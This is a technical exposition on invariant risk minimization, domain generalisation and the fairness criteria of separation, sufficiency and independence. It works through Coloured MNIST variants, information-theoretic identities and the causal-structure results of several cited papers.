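IRMv1 checks one number per environment, whereas sufficiency must hold at every value of z. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, by Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, shows how far a representation can be from satisfying sufficiency and still pass IRMv1's check. It uses the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST, with labels of −1 and 1 and half the squared error as the loss. The digit group now matches the label 90% of the time, and colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

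The three models in the table all predict the label that the digit group indicates and differ only in confidence. A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a 90% probability. The last row is the solution that IRMv1 approaches as λ grows.

| Model | Prediction when colour agrees | Prediction when colour disagrees | Training loss, colour 80% right | Training loss, colour 75% right | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
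| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Digit group only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, and its test loss is higher. Its penalty is still zero because two errors cancel. In the environment where colour is right 80% of the time, the correct prediction is 0.95 when the clues agree and 0.38 when they disagree. The model is slightly overconfident in the 74% of cases where they agree and very underconfident in the other 26%. Weighted by frequency and the size of the prediction, the two errors are +0.0069 and −0.0069.

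More environments would not expose the problem. For any fixed model, the quantity that IRMv1 squares is a linear function of colour's error rate, and a linear function that is zero at two points is zero everywhere. Kamath and colleagues find that IRMv1 keeps choosing this model however many environments are added in which colour is wrong less than 28% of the time. Solving the full IRM problem, with unrestricted classifiers, would yield the digit rule from any two of these environments.

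The effect was milder in trained networks. On images with these error rates, IRMv1's test loss was about the same as ERM's, rather than worse. On the original Coloured MNIST, IRMv1 was clearly better than ERM over 100 runs with random settings. But when Kamath and colleagues used the training objective to choose among those runs, the chosen network did worse in testing than always predicting zero.

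Federici and colleagues found a similar gap between the criterion and the method. On the data where the environment changes the digits, they optimised sufficiency directly, using digit and colour as inputs, and removed the latent test error. Networks trained with IRM on the pictures did not come close to removing it. They suggest that this is because IRMv1 accepts solutions that are not sufficient, and because its gradient quickly becomes too small to change the encoder. Larger batches reduced the noise in the gradient but did not increase its size.

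Sampling noise also limits how large λ can be. Kamath and colleagues take three environments in which IRM finds the digit rule, then shift the error rates of digit and colour by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might. After this shift, no useful rule satisfies the constraint exactly, so an unlimited λ leaves only the constant prediction of zero. λ must therefore be large enough to remove the colour but small enough to keep the digit. The right value depends on the sample size, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

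### More than one invariant rule

Even the full IRM problem can select the wrong rule when several rules are invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct data with two features that each predict the label in the same way in every environment. No rule that combines the two is invariant, so IRM has to select one. The first feature's rule has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the second's has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ describes the environment and lies between −1/6 and 1/3.

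If θ is negative in all training environments, IRM chooses the second feature, whose loss can rise to almost 0.50 elsewhere, even though the first feature has a lower worst-case loss. The second feature satisfies sufficiency perfectly, but it is uninformative more often in some environments than in others. Requiring independence as well would exclude it. However, when label frequencies differ between environments, no useful representation can satisfy both conditions.

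### Pseudo-invariant features and the number of environments

A spurious feature can also look invariant because there are too few training environments. Suppose a program scores each photograph for lesions, brightness and tint. Each score is the label (−1 or 1) times a strength, plus independent noise of variance 1. The lesion score has strength 1 in every clinic. Brightness and tint have strengths 2 and 1 in the first training clinic, and 1 and 2 in the second.

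Brightness and tint each differ in strength between the two clinics, but their sum has strength 3 in both. An encoder that outputs the lesion score and this sum satisfies the IRM constraint exactly. It allows 99% accuracy in training, compared with 98% for the sum alone and 84% for the lesion score alone, so IRM selects it. In a third clinic where the strengths are −2 and −1, the resulting classifier is right for 7% of patients.

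Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. They assume that the stable and spurious features are Gaussian within each class, that class proportions are the same in every environment, and that the training data are unlimited. If the encoder is linear and there are d spurious features, two results hold under mild conditions.

- With more than d training environments, every useful solution of the IRM problem ignores the spurious features.
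- With d or fewer, some solution uses them, satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the best invariant rule.

This is because a combination of spurious features looks stable only if the ratio of its strength to its noise variance is the same in every training environment. Each environment adds one linear equation for the combination's d weights. In the example, adding a third training clinic with strengths 2 and 0 would leave the equations with no solution.

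Other criteria share this weakness with IRM. The sum of brightness and tint has the same distribution within each class in both training clinics, so it also satisfies separation and independence. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to V-REx and similar methods.

Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier given a condition for linear regression. It requires about d − r + d/r environments that differ in sufficiently varied ways, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the rank of the representation. For 10 stable and 100 spurious features, the best representation has rank 10, so the formula gives 111 environments, compared with 101 for the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Both are far more than the number of hospitals in most medical data sets.

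Arjovsky and colleagues call their condition pessimistic, since two environments were enough in their experiments. On Coloured MNIST this result agrees with the theory, because colour is a single spurious feature. In a simulation with 10 causes and 10 effects of the label, three environments were enough for IRM to estimate the weights more accurately than ERM, often by orders of magnitude. So few may have been enough because those environments differed only in the amount of noise, whereas the theorem allows each environment to change the spurious features in a different direction.

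Kamath and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion for inputs with finitely many values. If the data distribution is an analytic function of the environment's parameters (a strong form of smoothness), almost any two training environments determine all the invariant representations. Finitely many inputs can be merged in only finitely many ways, so a coincidence like the sum of brightness and tint is unlikely. This argument does not carry over to continuous features, which an encoder can combine in infinitely many ways. Even for finitely many inputs, it is not enough for the distribution to vary continuously with the environment's parameters, because it may begin to change in a new way just outside the range of the training environments.

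### Non-linear encoders

For non-linear encoders, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that counting environments no longer helps. They construct an encoder that behaves differently in two regions.

1. Around the average spurious features of each training environment, draw a ball large enough to contain nearly all examples from that environment.
2. Inside the balls, output only the stable features.
3. Outside them, output all features, and let the classifier use them as ERM would.

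On almost all training data, this model matches the best invariant rule. The share of training examples outside the balls shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows. For 100 features and one choice of radius, it is at most about 4 in a million. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks even faster, so no realistic sample would distinguish this model from an invariant one. In a test environment far from all the training environments, nearly every example falls outside the balls and the model behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations are also reversed strongly enough, the model is wrong on more than 97% of examples.

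The theorem proves that such an encoder exists but does not show that training would find it, and a network has no obvious reason to learn a boundary around each training environment. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the encoder can in effect memorise them. Still, the result means that no guarantee for non-linear IRM can rest on a small penalty alone. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that such a guarantee would be possible if the training environments covered the whole range of spurious features, but ERM could then be expected to do just as well.

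### Adding an information bottleneck

Sufficiency does not help when the stable features contain everything that the input reveals about the label. Ahuja and colleagues call such features fully informative. If a picture's label depends only on the animal's shape, the shape and background together predict the label equally well in every location. The whole image then satisfies sufficiency, and an encoder that keeps the background is not penalised. They argue that most data sets with human labels have fully informative stable features, because annotators look at the object and ignore the background.

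In the original Coloured MNIST, by contrast, colour adds information that the digit lacks, and this information changes between environments. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, found that whether ERM or IRM is better depends on how the data are generated. IRM did much better than ERM on the original data, but no better on a version in which the digit was fully informative.

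Ahuja and colleagues analyse linear classification with fully informative features, where labels may be flipped at a fixed rate. They assume that a gap separates the stable features of the two classes and that training covers every value these features can take in testing. If training also covers all combinations of stable and spurious features, both ERM and IRM generalise, even when the classifier uses spurious features. If the spurious features can leave their training range, both methods fail.

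The proposed remedy is to choose, among the invariant rules with low training loss, the one whose output has the least entropy. Since entropy is hard to optimise, the practical version penalises the variance of the output:

minimise the sum over environments of R_e(Φ) + λ × (IRMv1 penalty) + γ × Var(Φ).

The main theorem covers two cases.

- With fully informative features, linear classification and the coverage condition on stable features, the bottleneck gives generalisation with or without the IRM constraint. It also requires that in training the spurious features are a linear function of the stable ones plus bounded noise.
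- In linear regression where spurious features add information about the label, the IRM constraint gives generalisation with or without the bottleneck. This takes more than 2d sufficiently varied environments, where d is the number of inputs.

Only the combination succeeds in both cases, so Ahuja and colleagues recommend it to users who do not know which case they face. Their tests on small artificial problems with three training environments partly support this recommendation. The last column gives results for a model trained on data without the spurious correlation.

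| Problem | ERM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM | IRM with bottleneck | No spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, spurious features add information (squared error) | 13.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| Classification, stable features fully informative (error rate) | 42% | 0% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Classification, spurious features add information (error rate) | 48% | 49% | 48% | 48% | 1% |

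The IRM penalty accounted for most of the gain on the first problem, and the bottleneck solved the second completely. On the third, every method did little better than guessing.

The theorem's conditions are also hard to meet in practice. For classification, the limit on training loss must equal the rate of label noise, so a user would have to know that rate. The proofs cover only linear models, and replacing entropy with variance is an approximation. The combined method also has two weights to tune, λ and γ, and users can't reliably choose either from the training environments' data.

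## Why the three criteria rarely hold together

In the earlier examples, the lesion mark satisfied separation but violated sufficiency, the blood-sugar reading did the opposite, and both violated independence. A better encoder can shift such violations from one criterion to another, but it cannot remove them all when the rate of disease differs between clinics. This is because one equation links the amounts by which a representation violates the three criteria:

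I(E;Z|Y) + I(E;Y) = I(E;Y|Z) + I(E;Z).

From left to right, the terms are the violation of separation, the dependence between label and environment, the violation of sufficiency, and the violation of independence. The encoder affects every term except I(E;Y), which is a property of the data.

### Deriving the equation

Both sides equal I(E;Y,Z), the information that the label and the representation together give about the environment. The chain rule of mutual information expands this as I(E;Y) + I(E;Z|Y) starting with the label, or as I(E;Z) + I(E;Y|Z) starting with the representation. This holds for any encoder, any number of labels and any process that generated the data.

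The two earlier examples give the following values in nats, if the clinics in each pair are equally large.

| Representation | Separation | I(E;Y) | Sufficiency | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion mark, clinics A and B | 0 | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Blood sugar, clinics C and D | 0.070 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.086 |

In each row, the first two numbers have the same sum as the last two.

*Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (2021) splits two of the violations further:

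separation violation = [I(Y;Z|E) − I(Y;Z)] + I(E;Z),

sufficiency violation = [I(Y;Z|E) − I(Y;Z)] + I(E;Y).

Subtracting one line from the other gives the equation above. The bracket, which both lines share, is the information Z carries about the label within an environment minus the information it carries in the pooled data. On the original Coloured MNIST, colour carries an average of 0.280 nats about the label within a training environment and 0.270 nats in the pooled data. Colour violates both separation and sufficiency by the difference, 0.010 nats. Changing the encoder to shrink the bracket without changing I(E;Z) therefore reduces both violations. If I(E;Z) also changes, one violation can fall while the other rises.

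### Two criteria at a time

The table shows what follows if two of the criteria hold exactly. The last column lists the cases in which both can hold even though label frequencies differ between environments.

| Criteria that hold | What the equation gives alone | What a further argument gives | Remaining cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence and sufficiency | I(E;Y) = 0 | Nothing more is needed | None |
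| Independence and separation | I(E;Y\|Z) = I(E;Y) | With two labels, I(E;Y) = 0 or Z is useless | A useless Z; some useful Z with three or more labels |
| Separation and sufficiency | I(E;Z) = I(E;Y) | I(E;Y) = 0 if every combination of values can occur | Perfect prediction; some imperfect Z with three or more labels |

If independence and sufficiency both hold, the right side of the equation is zero. Neither term on the left can be negative, so I(E;Y) must also be zero. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) reaches the same conclusion from the rules of conditional independence.

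The equation also gives the size of the conflict, since the two violations must add up to at least I(E;Y). In clinics A and B, where 10% and 30% of patients are ill, that minimum is 0.032 nats. A perfect diagnosis puts all of it on independence, a constant representation puts all of it on sufficiency, and the lesion mark divides it between them. The sum exceeds the minimum exactly when the representation also violates separation. (The lower bound of Zhao and colleagues expresses a related cost of independence as an error rate.)

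If the label frequencies are the same everywhere, the conflict disappears. The equation then reads

separation violation = sufficiency violation + independence violation,

so a representation that satisfies separation satisfies all three criteria. For the whole image in the original Coloured MNIST, for example, the violations are 0.00997 = 0.00854 + 0.00143.

**Independence and separation.** The equation does not rule out this pair. It implies only that the violation of sufficiency equals I(E;Y), as it does for a constant representation. With two labels, Barocas and colleagues complete the argument by writing the frequency of a feature value in each environment as an average over the labels. Under separation, the share of marked patients in clinics A and B differs by

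(difference in disease rates) × (difference in marking rates between ill and healthy patients).

For the lesion mark this is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the gap between 26% and 38%. Independence requires the product to be zero for every feature value. So either the clinics have the same rate of disease, or every feature value is as common among ill patients as among healthy ones, which makes the representation useless for predicting disease.

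With three labels, differences in label frequency can cancel out. Suppose a program marks 20% of healthy patients, 50% of those with mild disease and 80% of those with severe disease at every clinic. One clinic has 40% healthy, 20% mild and 40% severe cases, and another has 20%, 60% and 20%. The program marks half of the patients in both, so the mark satisfies independence as well as separation, and it is informative about the disease. But it violates sufficiency, because a marked patient has a 64% chance of severe disease in the first clinic and a 32% chance in the second. If the clinics are equally large, the violation is 0.086 nats, the full value of I(E;Y).

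**Separation and sufficiency.** Here the equation implies that Z carries exactly as much information about the environment as the label does, which is possible. To exclude the pair, take a feature value z and a label y that can occur together. Under separation, z adds nothing about the environment once we know y, so P(e|y,z) = P(e|y). Under sufficiency, y adds nothing once we know z, so P(e|y,z) = P(e|z). Therefore

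P(e|y) = P(e|z).

If the same z also occurs with another label, that label must have the same environment probabilities. So with two labels, if even one feature value occurs in both ill and healthy patients, the disease rate must be the same in every clinic.

Barocas and colleagues state the general result under a stronger condition, that every combination of environment, feature value and label has a positive probability. For a yes-or-no classifier they require only some false positives. (Strictly, a classifier that is wrong about everybody is also an exception, because reversing its output gives the label.)

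The proof does not cover perfect prediction, because no feature value then occurs with both labels. If Z equals Y, separation and sufficiency both hold, and only independence fails. This exception is little help when labels are noisy. On Coloured MNIST, nothing in the image determines the label, so no encoder can predict it perfectly. The wrong feature can also predict the label perfectly in training and so satisfy both criteria, as in the example where all the cows stand on grass.

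An imperfect representation can also satisfy both separation and sufficiency if there are more than two labels. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, construct an example with three yes-or-no signs. Each sign is independently present with probability 1/2 in one environment and 1/4 in the other. The label Y records which of the eight combinations a case shows, and Z records only the number of signs present. Separation holds because Z depends on the label alone. In both environments, all combinations with the same number of signs are equally likely, so sufficiency holds too, even though Z often leaves three labels possible. If the environments are equally common, Z and Y each carry 0.095 nats of information about the environment. The example works because Z merges only labels that imply the same probability for each environment, and real labels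 would match in this way only by coincidence.

### A score and a decision can satisfy different criteria

The incompatibility of separation and sufficiency applies when both are required of the same representation. Barocas and colleagues point out that it does not apply if sufficiency is required of a score and separation is required of the decision made by comparing that score with a threshold.

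The lesion mark shows how this can happen. Suppose each clinic combines the mark with its own rate of disease, using the correction for label frequencies. A marked patient then scores 31% in clinic A and 63% in clinic B, and an unmarked patient scores 3% in A and 10% in B. These scores are correct in both clinics, so they satisfy sufficiency. If both clinics call back patients who score above 20%, they call back exactly the marked patients, and this decision satisfies separation.

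The score itself violates separation by 0.661 nats because each value occurs in only one clinic and so identifies that clinic. The hospital also needed the local rate of disease, which the photograph does not provide. The example is therefore consistent with the theorem, and it shows that a model whose representation satisfies separation can still give calibrated probabilities in each clinic.

### Which violations an encoder can trade

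When a penalty only partly reduces one violation, the equation still limits how the others can change. Hamman and Dutta work out three cases in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024).

- If independence holds, the violation of sufficiency is at least as large as that of separation.
- If sufficiency holds, the violation of independence is at least as large as that of separation.
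- If separation holds, the violations of independence and sufficiency add up to I(E;Y), so reducing one increases the other by the same amount.

The equation gives all three directly, and in the first two cases it also gives the exact difference, I(E;Y). Hamman and Dutta add a finer division of I(E;Y,Z) into four non-negative parts: information about the environment that is only in Z, only in Y, in both, or only in the combination of the two.

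| | Only in Z | In both | Only in the combination | Only in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence violation | yes | yes | | |
| Separation violation | yes | | yes | |
| Sufficiency violation | | | yes | yes |
| I(E;Y) | | yes | | yes |

The data determine I(E;Y), so an encoder can only divide it between the second and fourth columns, trading independence against sufficiency. In principle, it can avoid the other two columns.

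It is easy to overlook information that appears only when two variables are combined. In one of Hamman and Dutta's examples, a hiring program accepts only the qualified candidates from one group and only the unqualified candidates from the other. If half of each group is qualified, both groups have the same acceptance rate, so independence holds. Yet anyone who knows both the decision and the candidate's qualification can infer the group with certainty. Separation and sufficiency each fail by 0.693 nats, the maximum for two equally large groups. Zhao and colleagues' encoder that aligned two environments with their labels reversed has the same defect.

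Hamman and Dutta also trained a network on the Adult data set to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Gender takes the place of E, and I(E;Y) is 0.037 bits. The table gives the violations in bits after training with different penalties.

| Criteria penalised | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| Separation | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.027 |
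| Sufficiency | 0.033 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Independence and separation | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Sufficiency with either or both of the others | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.037 |

The violation of sufficiency was lowest, at 0.019 bits, when training penalised only that violation. Adding a second penalty raised it to 0.037 bits and reduced the violations of independence and separation to zero. A network that gave everyone the same prediction would have exactly these values, so training had probably settled on a nearly constant output. Someone who measured only independence and separation would have judged the result a complete success.

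### When no encoder is sufficient

No encoder can add information about the environment that the input lacks, so I(E;Z) is at most I(E;X). Benger and Ligett put this limit into the equation and obtain

sufficiency violation ≥ separation violation + I(E;Y) − I(E;X).

If the input carries less information about the environment than the label does, no representation of the input can satisfy sufficiency. This can happen in fairness research when a company removes race or sex from its data to try to make its decisions fair, and in domain generalisation when hospitals use identical cameras but their patients have very different rates of disease.

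The same limit applies to any classifier that uses Z as its input. If I(E;Z) is smaller than I(E;Y), no processing of Z can restore sufficiency. The lesion mark carries 0.008 nats about the clinic and the label carries 0.032, so no prediction from the mark alone can be sufficient. The corrected score could be sufficient only because the hospital supplied its disease rate separately. When label frequencies differ between environments, a strong independence penalty can make sufficiency unattainable for every later stage of the model, because it pushes I(E;Z) towards zero.

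Processing Z further can never increase the violation of separation, so a classifier built on a representation that satisfies separation also satisfies it.

Benger and Ligett also show that the trade-off between sufficiency and separation is gradual. Given two encoders, one can build a third that picks one of them at random for each input and records its choice in Z. Its violations are weighted averages of those of the first two, so the lowest attainable violation of sufficiency is a convex function of the violation of separation. If the input itself satisfies sufficiency, this function also falls steadily to zero, and a model that meets sufficiency exactly may be able to reduce its violation of separation a lot by violating sufficiency slightly. The size of the reduction depends on the data, since the function may also be linear.

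### Two variants of Coloured MNIST

In the original Coloured MNIST, label and environment are independent, I(E;Y) = 0, so the digit group can satisfy all three criteria, and colour also satisfies independence. Label and environment are dependent in the two variants by Federici and colleagues used in earlier examples.

In d-CMNIST, the environment affects the digits. High digits (5 to 9) make up 40% of the images in the first training environment, 80% in the second and 50% in the test environment. The label depends on the digit as in the original.

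In y-CMNIST, the environment affects the labels, and label 1 makes up 40%, 80% and 50% of the images in the three environments. The digit depends on the label and agrees with it 75% of the time, as in the original dataset. In both variants, colour matches the label at the original rates.

The first training environment has three times as many images as the second, so the pooled training data contain equal numbers of both labels, as do the test data. This removes label shift between training and test, so a classifier that satisfies separation needs no correction for label frequencies. If the training environments were the same size, label 1 would make up 60% of the training data in y-CMNIST, and the correction would matter.

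Apart from colour, the two variants are the same data with the label and the digit group swapped. The equation shows how this affects the criteria. All values are in nats and are for the training environments.

| Data and representation | Separation | I(E;Y) | Sufficiency | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-CMNIST, digit | 0.0481 | 0.0152 | 0 | 0.0633 |
| d-CMNIST, colour | 0.0076 | 0.0152 | 0.0164 | 0.0064 |
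| d-CMNIST, whole image | 0.0549 | 0.0152 | 0.0059 | 0.0642 |
| y-CMNIST, digit | 0 | 0.0633 | 0.0481 | 0.0152 |
| y-CMNIST, colour | 0.0068 | 0.0633 | 0.0444 | 0.0258 |
| y-CMNIST, whole image | 0.0068 | 0.0633 | 0.0371 | 0.0331 |

For the digit in d-CMNIST, the equation reads 0.0481 + 0.0152 = 0 + 0.0633. In y-CMNIST it reads 0 + 0.0633 = 0.0481 + 0.0152, the same numbers with the two sides exchanged. The other rows agree up to rounding. (For the independence violation of colour in d-CMNIST, Federici and colleagues print 0.000636. Recalculating it from their definitions gives 0.00636, and only this value satisfies the equation, so the printed figure appears to have one zero too many.)

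The digit is the stable feature in both variants, but how its violations compare with colour's depends on the criterion and the variant. In d-CMNIST, the digit satisfies sufficiency exactly but violates independence ten times as much as colour does. In y-CMNIST, it satisfies separation exactly but violates sufficiency more than colour does.

No encoder can satisfy sufficiency in y-CMNIST. The whole image carries 0.0331 nats of information about the environment and the label carries 0.0633, so by Benger and Ligett's inequality every representation violates sufficiency by at least 0.0302 nats. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* uses such unavoidable violations as evidence about which criterion suits the data.

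### Optimising the criteria directly

Federici and colleagues first tested the criteria without the approximations that practical methods need. Only the colour and the digit in a picture are related to the label or the environment, so they replaced each picture with one of 20 combinations of colour and digit. The encoder was a table that gave the probabilities of 64 possible outputs for each combination. With so few values, they could calculate every mutual information exactly and minimise the true objective by gradient descent. They trained a new encoder for each penalty weight, varying λ from 0 to a million for the three criteria. For the information bottleneck they stopped at 10, because a weight of 2 was usually enough to make the output constant.

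The table gives the cross-entropy in the test environment, in nats, for four simple encoders, each with the classifier that best fits the pooled training data. These values follow from the definitions of the data sets.

| What Z keeps | Original data | Either variant |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and digit | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Colour | 1.72 | 1.89 |
| Digit | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A useful criterion should make the encoder represent the digit. Any value above 0.69 is worse than discarding the picture. Federici and colleagues report the following results under a strong penalty, where "works" means that the criterion removed the latent test error without discarding all label information.

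| Data | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Coloured MNIST | fails | works | works |
| d-CMNIST | fails | fails | works |
| y-CMNIST | fails | works | fails |

Every criterion that works is one that the digit satisfies exactly. The only case where the digit satisfies a criterion exactly and the criterion still fails is independence on the original data, because colour also satisfies it and has a lower training loss. Enforcing independence can then do worse than ERM, since a model that uses colour alone has a higher test loss than one that uses the whole image.

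In d-CMNIST, neither independence nor separation improved on the information bottleneck, which ignores the environment. Environment labels therefore helped there only when the method used them for the right criterion.

Even the right criterion needs a large weight, λ. Using only the digit instead of the whole image raises the training loss by about 0.245 nats in both variants. In d-CMNIST, it lowers the sufficiency violation by only 0.0059, so the digit achieves a better objective only when λ is above about 42. For separation in y-CMNIST, the threshold is about 36.

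### Where trained networks miss their criterion

Federici and colleagues then trained networks on the actual pictures with five methods, all using the same encoder and classifier. The variational information bottleneck (VIB) approximates the bottleneck penalty. DANN is meant to promote independence, CDANN separation, IRM sufficiency, and V-REx both sufficiency and independence. Each network trained for 3,000 steps with no penalty, then for another 22,000 while the penalty weight λ rose steadily, so a single run covered a range of weights. By the end, λ had reached about 440 for DANN, CDANN and IRM, 110 for V-REx and 1.1 for VIB.

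Federici and colleagues compared the path of each network's training and test losses with the path from direct optimisation.

| Data | Networks close to their criterion | Networks that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Original Coloured MNIST | Most | VIB |
| d-CMNIST | DANN, CDANN | IRM |
| y-CMNIST | | CDANN, IRM |

Following a criterion closely did not help when the criterion was wrong for the data. On d-CMNIST, DANN and CDANN both followed their criteria closely but did no better than VIB. The failures of IRM on d-CMNIST and CDANN on y-CMNIST are more serious, because directly optimising each method's criterion had succeeded on the same data.

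VIB departed from its criterion because what it discards (colour, digit or handwriting style) depends on what the network finds easiest to encode.

The discriminator was the main difficulty for the adversarial methods. Every change to the encoder alters the problem the discriminator has to solve, so Federici and colleagues updated the discriminator 64 times for each encoder update. Fewer updates made training less stable and the results worse, especially on the two variants. Even with 64 updates, CDANN remained unstable on y-CMNIST. Training compute grows in proportion to the number of updates, so this remedy is computationally demanding for large models.

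IRM and V-REx, which have no discriminator, were sensitive to batch size because their penalties depend on squared gradients and on the variance of losses, which are noisy when a batch is small. Federici and colleagues gave these two methods batches of 4,096 images, compared with 256 for the others. Larger batches generally made both methods more stable and improved their results, but IRM's penalty gradient still soon became too small to change the encoder.

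A calculation supports the view that IRM failed because of its training. A classifier that uses only the digit and predicts the corresponding label with 75% confidence has an IRMv1 penalty of zero in every environment of both variants, yet IRM ended far from this solution. The penalty is zero in d-CMNIST because the digit satisfies sufficiency. In y-CMNIST the digit does not, but the classifier's confidence errors on high and low digits cancel out, and the penalty depends only on their sum.

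The same calculation may explain why V-REx gave a better trade-off between training and test loss than VIB on y-CMNIST. The digit violates both of the criteria that V-REx targets there, but the digit classifier has a loss of 0.56 in every environment of both variants, so its variance penalty is zero. The zero penalty depends on the digit group being equally reliable for both labels, so that a change in label frequencies leaves the average loss the same. If the digit group were right for 90% of images with label 1 and 60% of images with label 0, the loss would change with the label frequencies, and V-REx would penalise the stable feature.

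Federici and colleagues repeated the network experiments with a convolutional encoder, the usual type for images, and found consistent results. The objective and its optimisation therefore seem to matter more than the architecture. The evidence is limited to one family of artificial data with a single spurious feature, and to three runs per method. Plotting the whole path also shows how well each method can do with its best penalty weight, but a user without test labels would have to find that weight another way.

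## Which criterion each causal structure implies

Sufficiency suits d-CMNIST, where the label depends on the digit, and separation suits y-CMNIST, where the digit depends on the label. Wang and Veitch give a general rule for choosing a criterion from the causal structure. They define a class of problems in which a model ought to ignore some factor, argue that only three families of causal structure fit the definition, and derive one criterion for each family.

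### Reading independence from a causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. A path between two variables may follow arrows in either direction, and two variables are independent if every path between them is closed. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard rules for when a path through three variables in a row is closed.

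- In a chain, A → B → C, and in a fork, A ← B → C, the variables A and C are generally dependent. They become independent given B.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, the variables A and C are independent. They become dependent given B, or given anything that B affects.

Colliders are less intuitive. Suppose a nurse rejects a photograph if the room is dark or the patient's lens is cloudy, and these two problems are unrelated. They are related among the rejected photographs, because if the room wasn't dark, the lens must have been cloudy.

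A longer path is closed if any link in it is closed. An open path normally makes the variables at its ends dependent, although the effects of several paths can cancel out by coincidence.

### Spurious factors and counterfactual invariance

In Wang and Veitch's setting, a spurious factor S affects the input X but not the label Y. A hidden variable U is a cause of both S and Y, which makes them dependent. Environments differ only in how common each value of U is, so

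P_e(X,Y) = sum over u of P_e(u) × P(X,Y|u),

where P(X,Y|u) is the same in every environment. In the eye clinics, U could be the patient's age. Suppose that older patients have the disease more often and that staff leave the light on for them more often. Clinics with different mixes of ages will then have different correlations between light and disease, although age has the same effects everywhere and the light never causes the disease.

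A model that ignores the light should give the same output for a photograph whether the light was on or off. To make this precise, write X(s) for the input that would have arisen if S had taken the value s, with everything else unchanged. A representation φ is counterfactually invariant if, with probability 1,

φ(X(s)) = φ(X(s′)) for all values s and s′.

This requirement applies to each photograph, whereas independence, separation and sufficiency apply to distributions. Nobody can check the requirement on ordinary data, because each photograph exists in only one version.

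X⊥ denotes the part of the input that S does not affect. In the photographs, it might include whether a blood vessel is damaged. A representation is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on X⊥. A constant representation also meets this condition, so the goal is to find the counterfactually invariant representation that best predicts the label.

### The three families

Few graphs fit this setting. S does not affect Y, so the part of the input that S affects cannot affect Y either. The arrow between Y and X⊥ can point either way. If Y affects X⊥, U has to affect Y directly. If X⊥ affects Y, U can affect Y either directly or through X⊥, but not both, because U would then be a common cause of X⊥ and Y, which the setting excludes.

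The table shows the path that matters in each family, and which criteria X⊥ satisfies when the environment changes U.

| Family | Path | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | E → U → Y → X⊥ | no | yes | no |
| Confounded-descendant | E → U → X⊥ → Y | no | no | yes |
| Confounded-outcome | E → U → Y ← X⊥ | yes | no | no |

All other paths between E and X⊥ (or between E and Y, for sufficiency) run through a collider in the part of the data that S affects, so they stay closed.

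The retinal photographs are **anti-causal**, because the disease damages the blood vessels that the camera records. The path from the environment to X⊥ is a chain through the label, so conditioning on the label blocks it. X⊥ is therefore independent of the environment given the label, which is the separation criterion. The lesion mark from the earlier examples satisfies this criterion.

Wang and Veitch illustrate the **confounded-descendant** structure with predicting a disease from a large set of medical tests. Some tests reflect causes of the disease and others its effects, and their relation to the patients' demographics can change between hospitals. Here X⊥ consists of the direct causes of the disease. The path from the environment to the label is a chain through X⊥, so conditioning on X⊥ blocks it. The label is then independent of the environment given X⊥, which is sufficiency. The blood-sugar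 reading was an example of this structure.

An example of the **confounded-outcome** structure is predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful, where each type of product is an environment. Some product types may attract more upbeat people, who write more upbeat reviews and also call reviews helpful more readily. Their mood is then U, and the upbeat tone of their reviews is S. X⊥ might be how detailed the review is. The path between environment and X⊥ has a collider at the label, so it is closed unless we condition on the label. This structure therefore implies the independence criterion.

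As an example of the last case, suppose half the reviews of electronics and half the reviews of books are detailed. Readers find 60% of detailed reviews and 20% of brief reviews helpful for electronics, compared with 80% and 40% for books. The level of detail has the same distribution in both environments, so independence holds. Sufficiency fails because a detailed review has a 60% chance of being helpful for electronics and an 80% chance for books. Separation also fails, because 75% of the helpful reviews of electronics are detailed, compared with 67% of the helpful reviews of books.

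A single data set may contain more than one of these structures. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* describes hypothetical hospital records in which symptoms, biomarkers and vital signs each follow a different graph, and presents a method that aims to learn the structure from the data.

### A gap in the result for sufficiency

Wang and Veitch state their result for every counterfactually invariant representation, not only for X⊥ itself. The result holds for separation and independence, because discarding part of X⊥ cannot create a dependence on the environment. It does not hold for sufficiency, because a constant representation is counterfactually invariant but violates sufficiency whenever the rate of disease differs between hospitals. The proof covers only representations that keep all of X⊥'s information about the label.

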